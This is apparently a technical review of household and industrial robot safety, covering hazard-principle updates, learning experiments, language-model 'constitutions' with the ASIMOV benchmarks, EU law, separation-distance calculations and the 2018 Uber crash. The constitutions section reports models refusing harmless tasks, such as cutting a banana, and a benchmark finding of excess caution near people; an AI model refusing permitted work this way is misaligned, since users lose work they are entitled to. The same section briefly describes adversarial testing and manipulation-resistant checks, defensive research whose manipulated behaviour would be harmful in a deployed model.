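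$$\text{bowl} \wedge \neg\,\text{metal} \wedge \text{strong heat source} \;\rightarrow\; \text{risk} = f_{acc}\cdot f_{sev}$$

Before this change, the robot kept all bowls away from heat, so a mistake about a bowl's material made no difference. Now the result depends on the label "metal". If a steel bowl lacks the label, the robot still refuses to put it on the hot plate, which is only a false alarm. If a silver-coloured plastic bowl has the label, the safety principle's premise is not met, so the risk drops from 0.184 to zero and the robot may put the bowl on the hot plate.

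Weighting the risk by the robot's uncertainty does not solve the problem, just as it did not for the surface that might be a stove. A bowl with a 50% chance of being plastic would have a weighted risk of 0.092, which is below the limit, so the robot would put it on the heat. An exception should therefore require evidence, such as a marker that a resident has stuck on that particular bowl, that is much stronger than an ordinary label.

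The exception can also expose a gap that the old restriction had covered. A steel bowl on a hot plate will not melt, but it can burn the next person who picks it up. The designers did not need a principle about hot bowls and bare hands while the robot kept every bowl off the stove, but they need one once steel bowls are allowed there.

### When a restriction causes harm

A new restriction mostly reduces the work a robot does, whereas a relaxed one can cause it to miss a hazard. This suggests that a manufacturer should deploy new restrictions quickly and review relaxations at length, though the lost work still matters. *LEASH* (2026), which tests robots controlled by general-purpose AI models, reports that some models become overly cautious when people are near a physical robot, as they are most of the time in a household.

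The asymmetry does not hold when the blocked action was the safe one, as with the smoking pan that the robot left on the stove. Suppose a robot scalds someone and the manufacturer adds a principle against carrying hot liquid close to people. Ertle's rule set contains such a principle, which gives a risk of 0.1 at one grid square from a person, just enough to count as intolerable. Now a toddler reaches for a cup of hot tea on a low table. The robot could move the cup out of reach, but the principle would match as soon as the robot gripped the cup. While the cup is on the table, no principle matches, so the robot rates the situation as free of risk and leaves the tea there.

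Preferring restrictions is still a reasonable default where doing nothing is safe, but engineers also need to test whether new restrictions could block a rescue. SMOF's permissiveness check would not find this case, because it tests whether the robot can still move between its own states, and here the robot can still go anywhere.

### Manufacturer updates and learning on the robot

Ertle describes two ways to update a robot's hazard knowledge. Safety engineers can revise the knowledge base and send out an update, or the robot can learn during operation and make the change itself, which leaves it less dependent on outside help. He considers a combination the most practical. Robots would record gaps and inconsistencies and report them to a central office, which would examine the reports and arrange updates. He expects this process to make the knowledge increasingly complete.

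The central office can learn of rare hazards sooner than a single robot can because it oversees many robots. If a hazard arises once in 10,000 days of operation, one household robot will meet it about once in 27 years, but a fleet of 10,000 will meet it about once a day. The engineers can also test a correction before anyone depends on it. But if they relaxed a safety principle by mistake, the error would reach 10,000 kitchens at once, while a robot that learns something wrong on its own endangers only one.

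Most reports will also be evidence for relaxing a principle, because a robot can record every occasion on which a principle blocks a task but can't report a hazard it has missed unless a smoke alarm sounds or a person complains. The manufacturer therefore has to look for missed hazards elsewhere, for instance in accident records. This makes the steady progress towards completeness that Ertle expects less likely, and so do the new things that households keep buying.

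If the robot learns by itself, some limits should remain outside its control. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) describes software that lets robots improve their own physical behaviour. Its last set of constraints sits close to the motors and stays active even when the software above it or the communication link fails.

### Consistency, approval and tampering

Ertle and colleagues admit that rule-based systems alone are poorly suited to absorbing new knowledge, and they suggest adding a truth-maintenance system in future, which would record the reasons behind each conclusion. For example, the conclusion "this bowl may go on the hot plate" might depend on "this bowl is steel", which a resident has confirmed. If the resident withdraws that confirmation, the system withdraws the permission too. It can also find direct contradictions, such as a bowl that the object list describes as both entirely plastic and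 entirely metal. But it cannot detect an error that is consistent with the rest of the knowledge base. If everyone has entered a plastic bowl as steel, the robot could still put it on the hot plate and melt it.

For Ertle, whether a robot may learn depends on when and where it learns and who teaches it. He accepts learning in simulations and laboratories under qualified supervision. He also accepts it during development if the manufacturer can show afterwards that the results do not lead to hazardous situations. Teaching by unqualified users "remains critical", because they may misjudge the consequences and nobody knows their intentions. He would permit learning in general if the robot already knows the hazards and reliably avoids them. That condition is hard to meet, since the reason for refining the safety principles is that the robot does not know all the hazards.

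One workable division would let residents add restrictions but allow only the manufacturer's safety engineers to add exceptions or lower risk values. Changing a label can also relax the principles. When a resident confirms that a bowl is steel, they change only a fact about one object, but a principle stops applying to that bowl. The robot should treat any relabelling with this effect the same way as an exception or a lower risk value.

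The thesis discusses protection against tampering only in a footnote, where Ertle assumes that the designers have dealt with it. Software is usually protected with digital signatures. The manufacturer signs each update with a secret key, and the robot installs it only if the signature is valid. The robot should also reject older versions, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a genuine but weaker set of principles. A valid signature proves who issued the update, but its contents could still be wrong. The object list needs the same protection, because an attacker could change it instead of the principles.

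### Learning on a changing cliff

A robot that learns by trial and error has to encounter hazards before it can learn to avoid them, so Hans and colleagues (2008) let it explore in small steps, with a backup policy that brings it back from hazardous states. Ertle objects that this works only if a hazardous state precedes every accident and someone has supplied a way back from that state. When a hairdryer slips from the gripper into a full basin, no such state precedes the accident.

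Ertle measured how often such learners run into hazards, using a version of cliff-walking, a standard test for learning programs. A simulated agent crosses a grid from a start to a goal. It loses 1 point for every move and 500 for stepping onto a cliff square, which also ends the attempt. The cliff grows twice without warning, to represent a new hazard that the robot cannot recognise at first.

| Phase | Cliff | Attempts | Shortest safe route |
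|---|---|---|---|
| a | One square | 500 | 4 moves |
| b | Longer | 1,500 | 22 moves |
| c | 20 squares, with a single square left as a way past | 3,000 | 42 moves |

He tested two common learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both estimate the long-term reward of each move and correct the estimate after trying the move. He combined each algorithm with five strategies for deciding when to use the best-known move and when to try another.

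A count of falls would be misleading, because the grid is far more dangerous in phase c than in phase a. Ertle therefore divides by the danger of the grid:

$$HP = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if the agent did not fall}\\ \dfrac{1}{P(n)} & \text{if it fell after } n \text{ moves}\end{cases}$$

$P(n)$ is the probability that an agent moving at random would fall within $n$ moves, computed from the same kind of transition matrix as the safety margin. In phase c, an agent that makes 200 random moves is almost certain to fall, and its chance of reaching the goal is about 7 in a trillion. A fall after that many moves therefore scores about 1. If the chance of falling by then were only 10%, the fall would score 10.

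Ertle interprets an average of 1 as no better than random movement and an average of 0 as free of hazards. However, a random agent would average more than 1 under the printed formula, because early falls count more. For example, a random agent with a 10% chance of falling at every move would average about 3. Comparing the learners' averages with 1 therefore makes the learners look worse than they are.

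With the best settings, most methods fairly soon found routes without falls in all three phases. With the worst settings, the two simplest strategies never stopped exploring and kept falling. One strategy adjusts itself and needs no setting. It learned more slowly than the well-tuned methods, especially in phase c, but did better than the badly tuned ones.

All the methods entered hazardous states several times before they learned to avoid them, even with the best settings. For the simplest strategy, the best setting was to make no deliberate random moves. Ertle concludes that designers should not use these methods in safety-critical applications without dealing with this problem. Unlike in a real kitchen, a fall in his simulation only lowered the score, and he could try many settings to find the best ones.

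Many of the learners still did much better than random movement. Ertle therefore sees some value in learning as a last resort, when a robot's knowledge does not cover the situation and it might otherwise repeat the same mistake. The robot would need to know that something had gone wrong, so he suggests using the emergency stop button as the penalty signal. In the case of the plastic bowl, a resident might not press the button until they smelled fumes, and the robot would have to work out which of its earlier actions had caused the fumes.

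### Learning from demonstrations of danger

A person can show a robot where danger begins without letting an accident happen. In a second set of experiments by Ertle, a demonstrator wore a head-mounted camera, handled objects with printed markers, and pressed a key whenever the situation was risky. For each moment, a program stored 14 numbers describing the positions, angles and speeds of two objects relative to each other.

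In the ironing task, the risk was an iron sitting still on the board. Standing it upright or putting it in its rest was safe. In the stacking task, the risk was a narrow object standing upright on top of another, where it could topple. Each task had three demonstrations of about two minutes for training and a fourth for testing. The ironing test contained 1,100 moments, 200 of them risky, and the stacking test contained 772, 106 of them risky.

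Three learning methods produced the following results after three demonstrations. Recall is the share of risky moments a method recognised, and F1 also accounts for false alarms.

| Method | Ironing, recall | Ironing, F1 | Stacking, recall | Stacking, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radial basis function network | 88% | 0.82 | 44% | 0.58 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 79% | 0.77 | 62% | 0.73 |
| Decision tree | 85% | 0.80 | 61% | 0.66 |

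The first two methods are neural networks, while a decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions. The decision tree for ironing missed 15% of the risky moments and, judging by its scores, about a quarter of its alarms were false. An alarm that comes half a second late counts as several misses, so a missed moment is not necessarily a missed hazard. The stacking results are too poor for a safety function under any interpretation.

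More demonstrations did not always help. The stacking tree recognised 75% of risky moments after two demonstrations but only 61% after the third. Even when Ertle added the test data to the training data, the tree recognised only 63%. This could be because the tree was deliberately coarse, with each final answer based on at least 62 recorded moments, or because the demonstrator did not press the key at exactly the right times.

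Despite these scores, the decision tree has an advantage for refinement because engineers can read it. The ironing tree sensibly checked whether the iron was moving, whether it was in its rest and whether it stood upright. It also contained a check on another angle that Ertle identified as a leftover with no real meaning, and a reviewer could delete it. A reviewer would also see that none of the 14 numbers is a temperature, so the tree would raise an alarm about a cold iron too.

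Ertle recommends demonstrations mainly as a design aid, with engineers checking the learned rule before the robot uses it. He would restrict the method to the design phase for hazards with severe consequences, but would consider using it during operation where the consequences are minor.

### Robot constitutions

Language models have made it possible to write, revise and apply safety rules in ordinary sentences. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call a list of such rules a constitution. The robot's software places the list in front of each request to a vision-language model and asks whether an instruction violates it. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, generated the rules from data:

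1. A model looks at a photograph of an ordinary home or office and proposes a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table.
2. An image generator adds it to the picture.
3. The model invents several contexts for the new scene, with desirable and undesirable instructions for each.
4. It writes rules against the undesirable ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
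5. A merging program goes through the rules and keeps each one only if it adds something new and creates no ethical conflict.

An automatic process then amends the constitution. A language model invents a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, writes an amendment to cover it, and repeats these steps. For example, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being. Taken literally, it would stop a robot surgeon from performing a life-saving operation, so the amendment requires the robot to minimise harm instead. As with the toddler's tea, the original restriction blocked the safe action. But the amendment also makes the outcome depend on the model's judgement of which harm is smallest.

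Sermanet and colleagues scored constitutions with their ASIMOV benchmark, which draws on edited photographs, hospital injury reports and invented dilemmas. The score is how often the model agrees with human reviewers about whether an instruction is undesirable. In a second, adversarial mode, they told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution.

| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversarial mode | Average |
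|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 128 generated rules | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| 128 generated rules, ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The rise in the average from 58.6% to 84.3% comes mostly from the adversarial mode, where a model without a constitution had only the instruction to swap good and bad. In normal mode the gain was about four percentage points. Amending improved the generated rules but worsened Asimov's laws, so a manufacturer cannot assume that an automatic amendment will improve the rules.

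The score also weights false alarms and missed hazards equally, so an amendment that removed four false alarms and added three missed hazards would raise it. Decisions about refining the principles need a separate rate for each type of error.

Human review is supposed to catch bad amendments, and Sermanet and colleagues insist that people have the final say. But their best constitution is almost 298,000 characters long. Reading it would take about four hours, and checking 128 rules for conflicts means comparing 8,128 pairs. Sermanet and colleagues leave detecting such conflicts to future work. A constitution of 32 rules and 12,545 characters scored 82.3%, two percentage points below the best, and being easier to review seems worth the lower score.

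Rules in ordinary language can also be interpreted in odd ways. In a live test, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. An engineer could add an exception for fruit, but would have to add another exception for the next odd interpretation.

Sermanet and colleagues propose defending against attacks with a separate, guarded "safety brain" that checks every command before it reaches the robot's body. They did not build the full system, but they tested the check on seven dangerous commands from a manipulated driving model. The check caught all seven with some constitutions. It also caught all seven without a constitution when the checking model had extra instructions to reason and to resist manipulation. The test included no harmless commands, so it did not measure false alarms.

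### Newer versions of the ASIMOV benchmark

A new rule helps only if the model follows it. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark. Models were given a written limit, such as a maximum weight for each arm, and asked to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. The models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The leading models of September 2025 recognised the type of danger in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average, but GPT-5 did 40 percentage points worse on video. These models are now more than a year old, but the result still shows why engineers should test the robot's behaviour after changing a written rule, not just reread the rule.

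In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, for models that direct a robot through a whole task. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether the model refuses tasks that break operating limits, triggers a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close, holds back tasks that the robot probably cannot do, and asks for help when an instruction or scene is unclear. Requests for help matter for refining the rules because they can reveal a gap before an accident does. None of the four tests examines changes to the rules.

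Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model improved significantly at following safety instructions and detecting people. It stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. However, Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits users from relying on the model for safety-critical work. *ARC* (2026) argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but not sufficient, because it does not certify a whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

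### European law on self-evolving safety functions

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, covers safety functions that change through learning. According to a summary from the European Parliament, an outside body must assess six categories of higher-risk machinery. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and another is machinery with such a system built in, where the manufacturer has not sold the system separately.

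These rules apply from 20 January 2027. A correction moved the date from 14 January, according to a table by the consultancy IBF Solutions. In December 2026, the Machinery Directive of 2006 is still in force.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out, and Intertek warns that the term covers more than many engineers would assume. A robot that adjusts its own risk functions by machine learning during operation is very probably covered. Hand-written principles that engineers revise and send out as updates probably are not, since they do not learn. It is unclear whether the term covers a neural network that learned before delivery and then stays fixed. Updates from outside also carry duties, since the regulation requires those who modify machinery to assess the risk, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes.

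The Digital Omnibus, a law in force since July 2026, amended the EU's AI Act. The law firm Cooley explains that most of the Act's provisions for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery, and that the European Commission must instead write the relevant health and safety requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Those additions should apply by 2 August 2028.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves AI-specific safeguards unsettled for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. If a robot's safety principles could be changed, investigators would also need to know which version was running, who had approved it and which exceptions were active.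 During the transition, manufacturers may follow standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

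## Comparison with fixed sensor-based safety checks

Industrial robots have long relied on fixed sensor-based checks, which are much simpler than a world model. Each check ties a sensor reading directly to a slowdown or a stop. Engineers set this connection at design time, and it stays the same until someone reconfigures it. The check does not have to recognise objects, predict anything or compute a risk.

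### From sensor to stop

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam around the robot and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. In the robot cells of *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot's speed is its normal speed multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance $d$ to the nearest person:

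$$s(d)=\begin{cases}0 & d\le d_0\\[2pt] \dfrac{d-d_0}{d_1-d_0} & d_0<d<d_1\\[2pt] 1 & d\ge d_1\end{cases}$$

$d_0$ is the distance to the edge of the protective field, and $d_1$ is the distance to the edge of the warning field. If $d_0$ is 1.2 metres and $d_1$ is 2.0 metres, the robot slows to half speed when a person is 1.6 metres away and stops when a person is 1.2 metres away.

The scanner sends its signal to safety-rated logic, a controller that handles only safety functions and usually has two channels that check each other. The robot can keep moving only while the scanner signals that the field is clear, so a cut cable stops the robot just as a person entering the field would. The logic brakes the motors or cuts their power, whatever the planner has commanded.

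A contact sensor, such as a pressure-sensitive bumper, works through the same chain but responds only to touch, so the robot has to stop within the distance the bumper can compress. If the bumper can compress by 5 centimetres and the robot reacts in 0.05 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², it can drive at no more than about 0.35 m/s.

ISO 13849-1 sets requirements for the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions. *Towards safety4.0* classes it as a generic standard, meaning that it applies to many kinds of machine. The standard grades safety functions from performance level a to e by their average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the function from working when needed. The probability is between one in ten million and one in a million at level d, and ten times lower at level e. Safety integrity levels 2 and 3 in the related standard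 IEC 61508 cover the same two ranges.

At the highest failure rate that level d allows, one robot running day and night would have a dangerous failure about once every 114 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would have almost nine a year. The level covers how reliably the parts do what the engineers specified, not whether the specification is right, so a scanner can meet level d and still be watching the wrong area.

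A new edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in 2025. The sensor maker SICK writes in *More safety for humans and machines* that the old edition often required performance level d for every safety function, while the new one sets each function's level according to its risk. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) adds that the formulas for keeping robots and people apart have moved from a separate technical specification into a binding annex of the standard.

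Neither part of the standard covers the kitchen robot. The first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes service robots and consumer products. The second part, which covers the integration of robots into complete systems (ISO, 2025), excludes places open to the public. ISO also excludes inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal or acid. The calculation method is still useful outside factories because it depends only on how fast people and robots move and how quickly the robot stops.

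### The protective separation distance

The protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the required distance as a sum:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a halt.

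| Term | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Human travel until the robot has stopped, $S_h$ | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot travel during its reaction, $S_r$ | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot stopping distance, $S_s$ | 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 | 0.15 |
| Intrusion allowance, $C$ | assumed | 0.20 |
| Measurement uncertainty for person and robot, $Z_d + Z_r$ | 0.05 + 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Protective separation distance, $S_p$ | | 1.19 |

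The walking speed comes from ISO 13855. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a manufacturer's guide, gives 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for a reaching arm. The intrusion allowance is how far part of the body can get past the sensor before the sensor responds. For a light curtain, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) computes it as 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the thickness in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If d is 39, the allowance would be the 0.20 metres in the table.

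More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement, and most of that happens while the robot brakes, so slowing down early shortens the distance considerably. At 0.25 m/s, with the same braking force, the robot stops in 0.075 seconds and the total falls to 0.61 metres.

The calculated distance also depends heavily on the assumed human speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 m/s for people beside a small robot arm, because the workspace is small. With the paper's other values and steady braking, the distance is about 0.35 metres, but it would be 0.53 metres at the standard walking speed.

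The other values can change as the machine ages. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a robot needs a distance of about 1.90 metres when its brakes and sensors are in good order. If its reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, its braking weakens to 1.2 m/s², and the uncertainty rises by 10 centimetres, the required distance increases to 2.86 metres. Weaker brakes account for 0.70 metres of the 0.96-metre increase. A field that still ended at 2 metres would be 0.86 metres too short, even with the scanner and the logic working perfectly.

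The separation distance is harder to calculate for mobile robots because the hazard moves with them. BSI's *Safety of machinery positioning of safeguards* (2024) notes that the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 includes a dynamic separation distance for mobile machines that people may approach from any direction. The calculation is harder still for humanoids. A wheeled robot can brake and stand still, but a walking robot may fall if it loses power, so its stopping time depends on its balancing software and where it is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* concludes that engineers can already evaluate the sensors and the logic against performance level e, but not yet the robot's stopping reaction.

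The distance check cannot detect the hazard of a plastic bowl on a hot plate, because its inputs are speeds, times and positions, and none of these changes with the bowl's material or the plate's temperature. If nobody is within 1.19 metres, the check lets the robot put the bowl down. If somebody comes within that distance, the robot stops, possibly with the bowl over the heat. ISO (2024) states that ISO 13855 does not apply to hazards from heat, fumes or gases.

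Another fixed check for this case could use an infrared sensor in the gripper to keep the fingers closed over any surface hotter than 60 °C. It would need no object recognition and would be a good safeguard against melting bowls, probably more reliable than the plastic-and-heat principle. But someone would have to think of it, and the robot would need separate sensors for gas, live sockets and other hazards. The infrared check would also stop the robot from putting a steel pan on a hot stove.

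### The two approaches compared

| | Fixed check | Safety principles and a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards covered | Those tied to a sensor in advance, mostly contact and speed | Any combination of recorded attributes that matches a principle |
| Reaction time | Around a tenth of a second | About a second in Ertle's experiment |
| False alarms | Harmless objects in the field | Harmless objects that match a cautious principle |
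| Missed hazards | Whatever the sensor does not measure | Whatever the description omits or gets wrong |
| Verification | Engineers can measure each function separately | Recognition, prediction and rules all need testing, separately and together |
| Cost of change | New measurements and validation for each change | A new rule or label is cheap, but its side effects need review |

The two approaches cover different hazards because they use different inputs. The four hazards that the SMOF monitor handled on the runway robot all concerned speed or position, whereas three of the four principles in Ertle's server simulation concerned melting plastic, scalding or electric shock.

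The fixed check reacts clearly faster than Ertle's robot. Negri requires a warehouse robot to issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person inside its braking distance in at least 95% of cases, and within 150 milliseconds in all cases. Ertle's robot made a new plan about once a second. In that time a person walks 1.6 metres, which is more than the separation distance in the example. The learned Safe-Guard component adds only 32 milliseconds, so a world model does not have to cause such a long delay.

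Both approaches produce false alarms. A scanner's protective field with a radius of 1.19 metres covers about 4.4 square metres, close to half the floor of a 10-square-metre kitchen, so a household robot with such a field would spend much of its time standing still. In factories, excess caution reduces production. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that engineers typically hold the robot at a constant speed set for the worst possible collision at that workplace, which lengthens every work cycle. The world model can do better because it can distinguish a person from a box, but it does worse when its principles are deliberately broad, as with the rule that treats every stove as hot.

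Missed hazards are harder to compare because the published figures measure different things. Performance level d limits how often the parts of a safety function break down. The 2% that Mootz and colleagues guarantee for their learned filter is the share of hazardous proposals it accepts while all its parts are working. A fixed check can also miss hazards while its parts are working, but its performance level does not include those misses. In one of Negri's scenarios, a passing robot blocks the scanner's view for 67 milliseconds and a person walks into the blind spot. In another, somebody presses the emergency stop but radio interference blocks the signal, and the robot cannot detect that a command is missing.

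Fixed checks have their greatest advantage in verification. An engineer can measure how long the robot takes to stop, redo the calculation and push a test object into the sensor's field. To verify the plastic-and-heat principle, the engineer has to show that the robot recognises bowls and stoves, that the object list is right, that the predicted situations include the dangerous one and that the risk function returns sensible values. Proofs like Rashid's cover only some of these requirements.

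A fixed check is harder to update than a safety principle. A faster arm, a heavier load or a rearranged workstation requires new measurements and a new field. Software can reduce this work. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* tracks where people stand, proposes new fields and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space. Adding a safety principle takes a few lines of text, but an exception for metal bowls can leave an unintended gap in protection, and using machine learning to revise principles automatically may bring the robot under stricter European assessment rules.

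### One model for the planner and the check

A second safeguard is worth most when it fails independently of the first. The shared-model objection holds that Ertle's hazard check does not meet this condition:

1. The planner chooses actions according to the situations that the world model predicts.
2. The hazard check computes risks from the same predicted situations.
3. Some errors in the world model make a hazardous action look harmless.
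4. When this happens, the planner is willing to take the action and the check finds nothing wrong with it.
5. So the check gives little protection against errors in the world model.

The first two premises simply describe the architecture. In Ertle's thesis, the planning module generates the possible situations and passes them to the risk assessment server, which has no sensors of its own and returns the situations with risk values attached.

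The third premise is well supported. The mislabelled spatula, the stuck thermometer and the learned code that left out a visible block all produce errors of this kind. But other errors cause false alarms, as when the robot mistakes a cold plate for a hot one, and some have no effect on safety.

Correcting the fourth premise strengthens the objection. Ertle's planner selects a flat, free surface within reach regardless of what the bowl is made of, so it would put a plastic bowl on the stove even if the object list were perfect. The check is the only safeguard against this hazard, so one wrong entry for the bowl's material is enough to cause the accident.

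The conclusion covers only errors in the world model. If the model is right and the planner chooses badly, the check can still catch the mistake. Suppose the planner proposes a hazardous action in one decision out of 100 and the check misses one hazard in 100. If the two fail independently, a hazardous action gets through once in 10,000 decisions. If half of the planner's hazardous proposals come from model errors that also make the check miss the hazard, one gets through about once in 200 decisions. The check then halves the number of hazardous actions instead of cutting it by a factor of 100. Engineers call a fault that disables two safeguards at once a common-cause failure.

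Ertle proposes running several copies of the risk assessment server. Designers could build the copies with different compilers or run them on separate devices, and a voter would compare the answers. This protects well against faults inside the servers. If each of three copies independently gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, at least two are wrong in only about 0.03% of cases.

Voting cannot correct a wrong object list. If the list describes the plastic bowl as steel, every copy receives the same list, does not apply the plastic-and-heat principle and returns a risk of zero, so the voter detects no disagreement. Voting also misses hazardous situations that the planning module never generated and errors in the principles themselves. Three correct compilations of the misprinted fire formula would all return the same negative risk. Learned networks can also share an error, as on the slippery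 road surface.

A better design would give each copy different evidence. One could use the camera's object list, another an infrared thermometer, and a third a marker on the bowl. The copies would then often disagree, because a thermometer can measure heat that a camera image may not show. A majority vote would discard a correct warning from only one copy, so the voter should use the highest risk estimate instead. This increases false alarms. If each source raises a false alarm in 2% of harmless situations, independently of the others, the combined system raises one in almost 6%.

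### The Tempe collision of March 2018

A fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, shows how an independent check might have helped. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system had recorded.

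| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
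| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Unlike the Cruise taxi as it dragged its victim, the Uber car had an object for the woman in its model throughout. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and their operators had encountered jaywalkers.

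The planner and the emergency response both used these predictions, as the shared-model objection describes. For more than four seconds, the predictions gave the planner no reason to slow down for her, and the emergency function detected no emergency. The system reported no sensor or system failure. Redundant copies that received the same classifications would have produced matching outputs.

The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It hit the woman at about 39 mph.

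The delay may have mattered less than it seems, because most of the time the car needed to brake had already passed when the delay began. Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that immediate braking would still have left an impact speed of about 35 mph with this limit, or about 23 mph with the looser limit Uber adopted afterwards.

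The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists with a separate radar and camera. Uber's installation switched both off whenever its own system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because the brake module could not assign priority if both systems sent it a command.

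Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The system would have issued a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because braking gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results may be somewhat optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. According to the NTSB, the system worked for pedestrians and cyclists at up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that. The NTSB also reported that the system could reduce speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist, which would have left the car moving at 13 mph or more. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed track with the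 same model of car and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Together, the tests make it likely that the factory system would have prevented the death or at least made the impact much less severe.

The remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one months earlier. The NTSB concluded that disabling the Volvo systems without fully replacing their capabilities removed a layer of redundancy.

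After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and kept Volvo's braking active, so the two systems could have worked together earlier with some engineering. Uber also removed the one-second delay, retained the history of reclassified objects and allowed for jaywalking. In Uber's simulation, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber reported that removing the delay did not increase false alarms at the reduced test speed of 25 mph.

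### Designs with more than one layer

A robot can combine a world model with a faster layer below it. Voos and Ertle propose a two-layer design in *Online Risk Assessment for Safe Autonomous Mobile Robots*. The deliberative layer makes long-term plans and considers the risk of each predicted situation. The reactive layer carries out the plan by repeatedly computing the best next movement within limits set by the current risk.

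The reactive layer assesses physical risk, such as hitting someone too hard, while the planning layer assesses deliberative risk, such as bringing the wrong medicine. In the planning layer, the goal "deliver drug" carries a large risk by itself, but the risk becomes small once the robot has identified the right yellow box with high confidence.

This division lets the robot respond to each hazard in time, but the shared-model objection remains because both assessments use the same description of the situation. If the robot confidently mistakes another box for the yellow one, the rule lowers the estimated risk when it should stay high.

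Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Building Safer Robots*, describe a layer that they call the Safety Protection System, developed in Bristol. Its rules come from a hazard analysis of the robot's tasks:

1. Engineers break each task down into subtasks.
2. They look for hazards in each subtask with the SHARD guidewords and a checklist.
3. They rate every hazard by frequency and severity, in four classes from negligible to intolerable.
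4. For each hazard in the two worst classes, they write a safety requirement in a standard form.

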